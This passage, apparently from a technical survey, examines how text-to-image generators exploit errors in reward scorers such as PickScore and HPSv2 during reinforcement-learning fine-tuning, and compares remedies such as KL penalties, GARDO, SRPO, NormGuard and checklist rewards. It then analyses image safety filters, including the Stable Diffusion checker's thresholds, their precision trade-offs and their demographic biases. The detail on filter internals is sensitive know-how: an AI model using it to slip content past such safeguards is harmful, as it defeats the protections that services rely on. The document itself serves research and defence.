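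The last part is a rule for when to stop training. Black and colleagues chose the last good checkpoint by eye, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is hard to do at scale. Ba and colleagues automated the decision. They collected images from the early stages of collapse under each scorer and had a multimodal model summarise the signs. During training, the model checks new images for these signs. If it finds them, the system removes the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

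A simpler rule is to stop when any held-out measure has fallen by more than its normal fluctuation at two checkpoints in a row, and return to the last checkpoint before the fall. The limits should be set before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. Choosing the checkpoint is a mild form of optimisation, so the final human comparison should use new prompts.

In Ba and colleagues' run on CLIP score alone, with HPSv2 as the held-out measure, this rule would have selected the checkpoint at about step 200. By then, CLIP score had risen 3.4% and HPSv2 had fallen less than 0.1%. By step 300, CLIP score was up 6.6%, but HPSv2 was down 2.6%.

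## Limiting reward hacking

Developers can limit reward hacking by changing the optimiser, so that the generator changes less or in safer ways, or by changing the reward, so that it contains fewer errors to exploit. Each remedy slows learning, requires more computation or introduces a new bias. For several of them, the best evidence comes from rewards not based on CLIP, such as object detectors, so the results may not fully apply to CLIP.

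### What a KL penalty costs

Most developers start with a KL penalty, which slows learning because it discourages useful changes to the generator as well as harmful ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) measured this slowdown by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 without a penalty, but only to 0.81 with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01.

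A strong penalty can also keep a generator from learning to do things the base model rarely can. In a second experiment, researchers trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked it for ten, which the base model drew correctly 1% of the time. The success rate was 28% without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04. The mild penalty barely changed the success rate on the new task, although it lowered accuracy on the training task from 77% to 56%.

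With PickScore as the reward, a penalty can reduce the gain even more. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3 from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty. With one, the score rose only to 21.84, a gain about an eighth as large.

Longer training recovers much of the GenEval score lost to a KL penalty. GARDO also tests DiffusionNFT, a method that trains the generator towards its own high-scoring images and away from its low-scoring ones. With a KL penalty, GenEval was 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200. Without one, it was 0.94 after 400 steps. At these similar GenEval scores, the penalised model had a far better HPSv3 score (10.04 against 5.66), so the penalty did more than delay reward hacking. But it didn't preserve variety. The two trained models scored 13.7 and 11.8 on a measure of variety, compared with 21.8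 for the base model.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO is an attempt to keep the protection without the slow learning. A generator needs the penalty only for images whose scores are wrong. Nobody knows which images those are, so GARDO looks for ones that the training reward ranks much higher than other scorers do:

U(xᵢ) = w(R(xᵢ)) − (1/K) Σₙ w(R̂ₙ(xᵢ))

R is the training reward, R̂₁ to R̂_K are auxiliary scorers, and w is the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score. Because w depends only on rank, the scorers can have different scales. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the reward, 40% on one auxiliary scorer and 30% on the other, its U is 0.95 − (0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60. He and colleagues call U the uncertainty, but it can be zero even when the auxiliary scorers disagree with each other about an image.

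At the start of training, GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images with the highest U. The share grows by a tenth when the average U rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator at least every 100 steps. This keeps the penalty from blocking progress, but the penalty then limits only how fast the generator changes, not how far it can move from its starting point.

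The last part of GARDO protects variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. The distance is between embeddings from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text. If a good image has a near-copy in the group, its advantage therefore shrinks almost to zero.

| Training on GenEval, 2,000 steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
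|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by the group's spread | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without variety weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learns as fast as training without a penalty and avoids most of the damage, but PickScore and HPSv3 still end slightly below the base model. The variety score slightly overstates GARDO's benefit because it uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the training. He and colleagues also report gains on two other "unseen" measures, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, but GARDO uses both as auxiliary scorers to decide which images get the penalty.

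GARDO's main weakness with a contrastive reward is its choice of auxiliary scorers. The aesthetic predictor uses CLIP embeddings and ImageReward builds on BLIP, so both may share the errors of a reward such as HPSv2. When Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with ReFL, the aesthetic and ImageReward scores rose along with the reward while human ratings fell. An image that all three scorers overrate has a U near zero, so GARDO doesn't penalise it. The main GARDO experiments avoid this problem because they use an object detector and a text reader as rewards. The team also tested HPSv2 on FLUX.1-dev and reports better results than ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, but it judged those results mostly with scorers from the same family. A detector or a multimodal judge would be a safer auxiliary scorer for a CLIP-based reward.

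### Drift away from natural images

The formula for the ideal optimised generator multiplies the base model's probability for each image by an exponential of the reward. An image the base model can never produce therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. In practice, optimised generators do produce such images. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trace this to the way flow models work. Training changes the directions in which the model moves noise, rather than adjusting the probabilities of finished images, so the result can be an image the base model could never produce.

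They picture the base model's possible images as a surface in a much larger space of pixel patterns, and call any departure from it manifold drift. They prove that if a training step pushes an end point even partly at right angles to the surface, a small enough step will take it off. This nearly restates the geometry, and it doesn't show how often real training pushes that way. The paper's subtitle describes drift as a root cause of reward hacking, but the proof doesn't establish that.

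In a toy experiment that shows the effect, the data lie on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions. FlowDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation for flow models, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected sample. When weakly constrained to stay close to the base model, it put 92% of its samples in the preferred regions but none on the surface. With a much stronger constraint, 88% stayed on the surface but only 43% were in the preferred regions. Simply training on the preferred samples did well on both measures, at 94% and 88%.

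FlowDPO drifts because it can satisfy its objective by getting worse at rejected samples instead of better at preferred ones. Han and colleagues' remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term to prevent this:

loss = τ log [ 1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)² ℓ_w/τ) ]

Here Δ_w and Δ_l are the increases in the model's prediction error, relative to the base model, on the preferred and the rejected image. ℓ_w is the model's error on the preferred image, t is the noise level, and τ is a temperature. The first exponential falls if the model's error on the rejected image rises. The second exponential falls only if the error on the preferred image falls, and it matters most near the end of denoising, when t is close to 0.

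The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for the accuracy of written text:

| Training | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| Preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

ThermoDPO had the best average gain, but the plain KL penalty improved the target more, and training on preferred images alone did better on everything else. These experiments all used a fixed set of pairs, whereas methods such as GRPO keep generating new images. Han and colleagues expect drift to be harder to notice with PickScore, which scores the whole image, than with a reward based only on text.

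These results suggest a simpler remedy of continuing to train on good images alongside the reward. DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning) builds this into the objective. An ordinary KL penalty averages over the images the generator produces, and the base model's probabilities may be unreliable for the strange ones. DDRL instead averages over a fixed dataset, which amounts to combining the reward with the usual training loss on that data. The generator must keep giving probability to everything in the dataset to keep this loss low, which also helps preserve variety.

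An exploit raises the ordinary KL divergence from the base model more than it raises the penalty computed on data. Suppose images that exploit the reward grow from 0.1% of the output to 13% and everything else keeps its proportions. The KL divergence is then 0.51. If the dataset contains no such images, the penalty computed on data rises by only log(0.999/0.87), or 0.14. Training on real data is therefore better at preserving the generator's existing abilities than at preventing new faults, and the dataset has to be good enough to be worth staying close to. Shen and colleagues tried something similar when they replaced the generated images in their training with real photographs. They report a further clear gain in realism but support it only with example images.

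Another form of drift is easy to measure. At each denoising step, a flow model outputs a velocity, the direction and distance to move the image. Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, found that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made these velocities 5% to 15% longer than the base model's, with all three training methods they tried. If every velocity grows by a fraction δ, the finished image x in the model's internal representation becomes

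x′ = (1 + δ) x − δ ε

where ε is the starting noise. Since x and ε are almost uncorrelated, the average squared length of x grows by about 2δ. In the finished picture, the extra energy shows as stronger contrast, oversharpened edges and odd white balance. The researchers measured 24% to 46% more variation in brightness.

Shortening the velocities after training doesn't help. The PickScore stayed the same, but the images came out oversharpened with unnatural lighting, apparently because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities. NormGuard therefore acts during training:

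penalty = λ max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖²) / ‖v₀‖²)

where v is the generator's velocity and v₀ the base model's. Velocities shorter than the base model's cost nothing, and the generator can still change direction freely. With PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards and two base models, Pan and colleagues report better image quality according to multimodal judges, with most of the reward gain intact. They also found that NormGuard adds to the benefit of a KL penalty. It has no direct effect on wrong objects or ignored prompts, since a velocity of normal length can still lead to those.

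### Making small errors count for less

GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, which exaggerates tiny differences between similar images. One of the simplest changes on the reward side is to leave out this division. In the GARDO table, this recovered 0.14 of the 0.48 PickScore points lost during training, but only 0.18 of the 2.97 HPSv3 points. It may help more with contrastive rewards, whose scores are closer together than GenEval's.

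Another option is to quantise the scores, or round them to fixed steps. With steps of 0.01, a group of four HPSv2 scores between 0.2797 and 0.2803 becomes four scores of 0.28, and the generator learns nothing from these near-ties. A group scored 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29 is unchanged. At CLIP's usual multiplier, a step of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, so rounding also discards some weak but real preferences.

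Rounding can backfire if the division stays in place. Three images at 0.2849 and one at 0.2851 become three at 0.28 and one at 0.29, and the last one then gets an advantage of 1.73 for an original difference of 0.0002. Rounding without the division avoids this. Neither change corrects large, consistent errors, such as a strong preference for saturated colours.

### Scoring one image against two prompts

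Relative prompts aim at those consistent errors. Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization), scores each image twice with the same scorer. One text is the prompt with a desired quality in front, such as "realistic photo", and the other is the prompt with an undesired one, such as "CG render". The reward is the difference:

r = image embedding · (C₁ − C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two text embeddings. If the scorer gives reddish images an extra 0.02 whatever the text, the 0.02 appears in both scores and cancels. TextNorm also compares an image's score across several texts, but there the alternatives are wrong descriptions of the content.

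SRPO's human ratings are among the best for any remedy with a CLIP-based reward. Using HPSv2.1, it raised the share of FLUX.1-dev images that annotators rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, and for aesthetics from 9.8% to 40.5%. Training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO. The same training procedure without relative prompts reached only 5.9% for realism, so the relative prompts must account for most of the gain. But the words in the reward described realism, which is also what the annotators rated, so the result is better evidence that SRPO can steer a generator towards a named quality than that it protects against every kind of hacking.

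Both texts contain the prompt, so the subtraction cancels most of the reward for matching it, along with the errors. The GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. Shen and colleagues offer a variant that weights the texts as k C₁ + (1 − k) C₂. With k = 1.5, this is 1.5 C₁ − 0.5 C₂, and whatever the two texts share keeps a weight of 1. This restores both the reward for matching the prompt and the shared errors.

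SRPO works only with qualities the scorer can recognise. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training data, gave the best results. The rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts, and annotators mostly rated the images no better than those from the model before SRPO training. Using plain CLIP as the scorer brought only limited improvement.

### Mixing and retraining scorers

Many developers combine several scorers, hoping their errors will cancel. Sometimes they do, but often the combination only replaces one fault with another. CLIP score tends to favour underexposed images and HPSv2.1 oversaturated ones, and Shen and colleagues found that mixing opposed scorers produced a compromise between the two looks without removing either bias. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore plus a text-reading reward, text accuracy reached 0.91, the same as with the text reward alone,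 but the average PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's.

Combining reward scores is difficult partly because they vary on different scales. If one score varies by 0.5 within a group and another by 0.01, differences in their sum come almost entirely from the first. Multi-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, instead computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds the advantages. This makes each scorer's influence explicit but does not correct the scorer's errors.

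Even a varied mixture of rewards can leave out something important. *AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained LlamaGen, which builds images piece by piece, to generate images of the categories in the ImageNet photo collection. The reward was the sum of CLIP score, HPSv2, an image-quality model and a multimodal judge of realism, and training also included a KL penalty. The images matched their categories better, but recall, the share of the real photographs' variety that the generator covers, fell at every model size (from 0.54 to 0.48 for the largest). Each of the four scorers rates one image at a time, so none could detect the loss of variety.

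Pairwise comparison, as in Pref-GRPO, doesn't depend on the scale of a score, but a group of 24 images needs 276 comparisons instead of 24 scores.

Mao and colleagues keep the scorer but retrain it as the generator changes. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore and a set of high-quality reference images for each prompt. PickScore stays fixed as long as the references score higher on average than the generator's images. When the generator's images score higher, the researchers treat this as a sign of hacking and train the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to distinguish generated images from references. The generator then trains against the updated scorer.

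For quality, twelve evaluators preferred the retrained generator's images to those from ordinary training on PickScore in 70% of comparisons, although the average PickScore was almost the same (22.78 against 22.82). Compared with the untrained generator's images, the retrained generator's images won 72.6% of comparisons for aesthetics but still lost on quality, so retraining removed only part of the damage.

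The researchers got better results when they replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a frozen encoder trained on images alone. They trained the classifier to distinguish the generator's images from the references. The resulting generator beat the untrained one on quality, aesthetics and prompt match, and beat the generator trained on PickScore in 93.5% of quality comparisons. Both versions of the method depend on the references, which came from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Part of the improvement is probably imitation of that model, although simply fine-tuning on its images did clearly worse. A developer without a better source of images could expect a much smaller improvement.

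### A larger scorer is not enough

A much larger scorer might help if the problem comes from CLIP's small encoders and modest preference data. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of them work for Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users vote between images from two anonymous models. They trained a scorer on about five million of these votes, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, a generative model with 27 billion parameters.

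They then trained FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on different rewards. Two multimodal judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compared each trained model's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts from real users. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win. The model trained only on the Arena scorer won 51% of the comparisons judged by Gemini and 42% of those judged by GPT. The model trained only on PickScore won 46% with Gemini and 52% with GPT. In both cases the reward kept rising while the images increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

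Adding more contrastive scorers didn't help. A published recipe combining PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with object-detection and text-reading rewards in some stages, had win rates of only 29% and 40%.

A better scorer did help as part of a larger system. With the additional rewards described below, the win rate under Gemini rose from 54% with a scorer trained on 10,000 votes to 61% with 100,000 and 64% with all the votes. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 votes made almost no difference.

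### Checklists, gates and a veto

Ban and colleagues keep the preference score and add checks for what it misses. First, Gemini breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. For a colouring page with tiny skulls in a mandala, the questions are whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the questions that depend on them count as failed. A multimodal judge answers the questions for each generated image, and the faithfulness reward is the share of yes answers.

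The generator can also exploit this reward by adding extra objects that make the requested ones easier to recognise. For a prompt in which toys appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it added a solid wooden horse. A second checklist therefore tests whether the image is free of things the prompt didn't call for.

Applying the second checklist to every prompt does harm, because many people are happy for the generator to fill in a scene. A language model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. The second checklist counts only for strict prompts, about three in ten. With PickScore, this restriction raised the win rate from 52% to 58% under Gemini and from 50% to 61% under GPT. In a check of 400 prompts, people agreed with the model 89.5% of the time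 on whether a prompt was strict.

The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text that the prompt hadn't asked for, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt named another style. They made a detector for each fault. The text detector inspects a single image. The style detector compares the model's image with the base model's image for the same prompt, because a change in style is hard to judge from one image.

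A detector can only veto the preference reward:

z̄ = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. v is 1 if a relevant detector finds its fault and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a z of 1.5 gets 0, while one with a z of −0.5 keeps −0.5. Without a fault, z stays as it is. The total reward is the sum

R = z̄ + z_faith + g · z_constr

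where z_faith and z_constr are the two checklist rewards, normalised in the same way, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others.

An alternative to the veto is to add a reward for passing the detectors. With PickScore, this won 42% of comparisons judged by Gemini, against 57% for the veto. Ban and colleagues attribute the difference to the veto giving no reward for avoiding a fault, so the detectors don't become a new target. Normalisation may make the added reward work worse. If nine in ten images pass a detector, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a pass adds 0.33 and a failure subtracts 3, enough to outweigh almost everything else. The generator could then do best by avoiding anything likely to fail, such as written text. An added reward can still help. Realism improved when Hong and colleagues added their artefact reward to HPSv2, perhaps because their reward gives a graded probability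 and covers many faults.

| Reward | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT | Arena scorer, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score alone | 46% | 52% | 51% | 42% |
| With faithfulness checklist | 58% | 54% | 59% | 56% |
| With gated second checklist | 58% | 61% | 64% | 56% |
| With veto | 57% | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| Average of the last two models | 63% | 62% | 66% | 57% |

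The margins of error are 2 to 3 percentage points. The checklists clearly help, but they can't replace the preference score, since the faithfulness checklist alone won only 37% under both judges. Using the detectors as a veto works better than using them as an added reward, but no better than leaving them out. The veto helps in the last row, where the researchers averaged the weight changes of the model trained with detectors and the one trained without. Averaging two checkpoints of the same run gave only 56% with PickScore under Gemini, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining models trained with different rewards.

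The method takes a lot of compute. One run generates about 170,000 images, and at 18 questions per image, the judge must answer some three million questions on faithfulness alone. The method doesn't need the private votes, though. The averaged model still won 62% and 60% with PickScore and a set of 1,000 prompts that the team plans to release.

Human votes support the main result. On the live leaderboard, where users don't know which model made which image, FLUX.2's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, which is close to the judges' figures. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224 with the checklists and an extra reward for accurate text, a lead that means winning about 53% of comparisons. The margin of error on its new rating is 13 points.

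Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be luck. They chose the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts and Gemini judge that produced the reported win rates, which probably inflates those rates a little. Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand. Arena trained its scorer on votes from its own leaderboard, took the training prompts from the same users and measured success on that leaderboard. The ratings are good evidence that Arena's voters prefer the new images, but people with other tastes or purposes may not. A test by an outside group would be more informative than a further gain on the leaderboard.

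### Which remedy to try first

The first thing to try is always an earlier checkpoint, because it costs nothing. If the earlier images are still too close to the base model's to be useful, the choice depends on what went wrong:

| Symptom | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh contrast, oversharpened edges | NormGuard | Content errors remain |
| Photographs turn glossy or painted | Relative prompts (SRPO) | Weaker match with the prompt |
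| Images for one prompt look alike | KL penalty, then GARDO's variety weighting | Slower learning |
| KL penalty holds the reward down | GARDO's selective penalty | Auxiliary scorers share the reward's errors |
| Large updates from nearly equal scores | No division by the spread, or rounding | Consistent errors remain |
| Requested objects go missing | Faithfulness checklist | Extra objects and clutter |
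| Unrequested decoration | Second checklist, for strict prompts only | Bare images if the gate is wrong |
| One recurring fault, such as garbled text | Detector with a veto | Other faults pass |
| Good reference images score too low | Retraining the scorer on them | Imitation of the references |

Relative prompts, rounding and NormGuard need no second scorer, so they suit a small budget. A developer who plans to train on PickScore and has the budget for a multimodal judge should probably include the faithfulness checklist from the start. When Ban and colleagues trained on a preference score alone, the main failure was missing content, and neither using a larger scorer nor adding contrastive scorers fixed it.

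## Screening prompts and generated images for unsafe content

A scorer needs to do less as a content filter than as a reward function. It only has to classify each image correctly as safe or unsafe, and the images aren't optimized to exploit its errors unless users try to evade it. But it classifies each image separately, so its errors can't average out, and in many services nearly all the images it checks are harmless.

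### Two ways to build a filter

The simplest filter stores the embeddings of unsafe concepts, such as "nudity", and blocks anything too similar to one of them:

block if cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

Here e is the embedding of the prompt or image, cᵢ the embedding of a concept and tᵢ its threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design for prompt filters. Rejecting an unsafe prompt avoids the computation needed to generate an image, but a harmless prompt can still lead to an unsafe image, so the output must be checked too.

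Prompt and image checks need different thresholds. In CLIP, two unrelated captions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, while an image and its own caption rarely exceed 0.4. A threshold of 0.25 might be reasonable for images, but it would block practically every prompt. Prompt filters based on CLIP also handle negation poorly, so "a hospital room with no blood" may score about as high for "blood" as a prompt that asks for it. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each prompt with whole sets of harmful and harmless prompts instead of single concepts. When their method finds a harmful match, it edits only the offending part of the image, which makes a false alarm less disruptive.

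The second design trains a small classifier on labelled images. In its simplest form it is

p(unsafe) = σ(w · e + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. LAION's NSFW detector (for "not safe for work", mainly meaning sexual content) puts a small network in place of the single weighted sum. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documents a version of it for cleaning image datasets. It takes CLIP embeddings as input and can run on the same graphics processor that computes them.

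Q16, a filter that many researchers use, lies between the two designs. Its developers started from two sentences, "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and adjusted their text embeddings to fit 2,941 labelled images (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*). Q16 assigns each new image to the closer of the two embeddings. This is the classifier above with w equal to the difference between the two text embeddings and b equal to 0. If something about an image raises both cosines equally, the classification doesn't change, whereas the same increase could push the image over a fixed threshold for a single concept.

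### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker in early versions of Stable Diffusion is the best-known filter of the first kind. Hugging Face has published its code. The checker computes a CLIP embedding of each finished image and compares it with 20 stored vectors, each with its own threshold. Seventeen represent concepts that can block an image. The other three represent "special care" concepts, which only make the filter stricter.

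The checker looks at the special care concepts first. If the image exceeds the threshold for any of them, a number a becomes 0.01, and otherwise it stays at 0. The checker then computes a score for each of the 17 remaining concepts:

scoreᵢ = cos(e, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

If any of these scores is above 0 after rounding to three decimals, the user gets a black image. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and an image has a cosine of 0.195 with it. The score is −0.005, so the image passes. A special care match never blocks an image by itself, but here it would raise the score to 0.005, and the checker would block the image.

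An adjustment of 0.01 has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which is a noticeable change because CLIP's scores fall within a narrow band. Developers can make the whole filter stricter by starting the adjustment at a higher value, but according to a comment in the code, this also blocks more harmless images. Boykis (2022) concluded from the code that content safety still depends heavily on human judgement, since someone had to choose these thresholds by hand.

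Using 17 separate thresholds also makes false alarms more likely. If each concept wrongly matched 0.3% of safe images, and the errors were independent, the checker would block about 5% of safe images (1 − 0.997¹⁷). Related concepts probably wrongly match many of the same images, so the actual rate would be lower, but adding a concept never reduces it.

The code for Stable Diffusion's safety checker contains the concepts it screens for only as vectors. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* explains that the company hides the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Qu and colleagues nevertheless give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples, citing a settings file from LAION. Even less information is available about how well the checker works. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model, but its entries for training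 data, testing data and results contain only "More information needed". A developer who adopts the checker therefore has to measure its error rates.

A fixed list of concepts misses any content that doesn't resemble one of them. Qu and colleagues tested the checker only on sexual images, one of their eleven categories of unsafe content, because they judged that it wasn't designed to detect the others, such as hate or self-harm. Covering a new kind of content requires a new vector and enough labelled images to choose its threshold. A list of concepts also can't express an exception, such as allowing nudity in medical diagrams, because CLIP handles "not" poorly and "except" no better.

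Hugging Face's software for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, doesn't include the checker. A reply in *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on the company's forum, confirms this and gives code for adding the checker. The old thresholds may not suit SDXL's images, so anyone who adds it should test it again.

### Where to set the threshold

Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold. Its recall is the share of unsafe images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe images it flags. Reviewers and users usually notice a third number, the precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe. If π is the share of all images that are unsafe,

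precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Suppose a service generates 10,000 images, of which 1% are unsafe. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 90 of the 100 unsafe images and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged images are unsafe, a precision of about 15%. If 0.1% of the images were unsafe instead, the same filter's precision would be below 2%.

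Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The table shows the trade for this filter, assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe images follow two bell curves of equal width:

| False-positive rate | Unsafe images caught, of 100 | Safe images flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% |

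Each step towards a stricter filter wrongly flags more safe images per additional unsafe image caught than the step before. Going from 0.1% to 1% catches about 29 more unsafe images and wrongly flags about three safe ones for each. Going from 1% to 5% wrongly flags about 23 safe images for each additional catch, and going from 5% to 20% wrongly flags about 180. A developer can choose a threshold by deciding how many wrongly flagged images are acceptable for each additional catch.

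How precise a filter needs to be depends on what happens to a flagged image. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which introduced a way to steer Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content, rejected the model's built-in checker for its experiments because of its high false-positive rate, but called it suitable for warning users. A warning that someone can click away is a minor interruption, so a precision of 15% may be fine. The same precision is much worse if the user gets a black image, and worse still if the service suspends the user's account.

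The threshold should come from the service's own images. For a false-positive rate of 1%, someone labels a random sample, sorts the safe images by score and puts the threshold just below the top 1%. With 1,000 safe images, only ten lie above the threshold, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires enough unsafe images. With 100 of them, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and finding that many takes about 10,000 random images if 1% are unsafe. Searching for unsafe images with suggestive prompts is quicker, but those images may be easier to recognise than the ones that turn up unexpectedly.

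### Why thresholds don't carry over

A cosine threshold is specific to one encoder, because contrastive training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Another encoder could give the same image and concept a cosine several hundredths higher or lower. Anyone who replaces or fine-tunes the encoder has to recompute the concept vectors and choose every threshold again. A threshold on a classifier's output, such as 0.7, doesn't reliably transfer either. The output always runs from 0 to 1, but the classifier's weights fit only the embeddings of the encoder it was trained on.

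The type of image matters too. Suppose someone sets the threshold on photographs, using the 5% row in the table, and oil paintings score one standard deviation lower. The filter would then catch 61% of unsafe paintings instead of 90%. Its false-positive rate would fall to 0.4%, so users would complain less about blocked images even though more unsafe ones were getting through.

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* and found biases related to both style and gender. Services therefore need to check their filter thresholds separately for each style that makes up a substantial part of their output.

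### Photographs and generated images

UnsafeBench is the most detailed test of how well filters trained on photographs work on AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search the LAION-5B web collection and Lexica, a gallery of generated images. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. Removing unclear cases left 10,146 images, 40% of them unsafe. Agreement between the labellers was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no filter could match every label.

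They report F1, which combines precision and recall into 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the results for sexual content, the category that most of the filters cover:

| Filter | Based on | Photographs and other web images | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION NSFW detector | CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | CLIP | 0.692 | 0.815 |
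| NudeNet | Image classifier | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LLaVA | Generative model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | Generative model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The Stable Diffusion checker does worse on generated images than on real ones, although it was made for generated images. The LAION detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real images, also do worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded, a set of linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings, does better on generated images, most likely because its 800 training images were all AI-generated.

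Many of the generated images that filters missed were paintings or grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, Qu and colleagues took real images that the filters had classified correctly, redrew them in an oil-painting style of increasing strength and arranged them in grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style got stronger and the grids got larger. Only 17 original images were left after the researchers removed those whose content had changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Grids reduce accuracy at least partly because CLIP-based filters usually shrink an image to 224 pixels across, which leaves each picture in a four-by-four grid 56 pixels wide.

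Hateful images were the hardest category. Q16 missed 31% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe images, while GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. The difference may be mostly due to GPT-4V having a lower threshold for flagging images. If 1% of a service's images were hateful, about 4% of Q16's flags and 2% of GPT-4V's would be correct. Both missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

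An F1 score from a benchmark like this one is a poor guide to how a filter would perform in a working service, because 40% of the benchmark's images are unsafe. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.91 on that mixture, but 0.26 if 1% of images were unsafe.

### Whose pictures the filters block by mistake

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured these differences for three filters, including LAION's classifier with a threshold of 0.7 and the Stable Diffusion checker. They used about 11,000 web photographs and a similar number of everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection, labelled by how the people in them appear to others. A third set showed no people. They treated all the images as safe, so they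 counted every flag as an error.

| Images | LAION classifier | Stable Diffusion checker |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Everyday photographs, women | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Everyday photographs, men | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Web photographs, women | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Web photographs, men | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Web photographs, lighter skin | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Web photographs, darker skin | 1.9% | 1.6% |
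| Web photographs, ages 0–14 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Web photographs, ages 15–29 | 12.3% | 6.8% |
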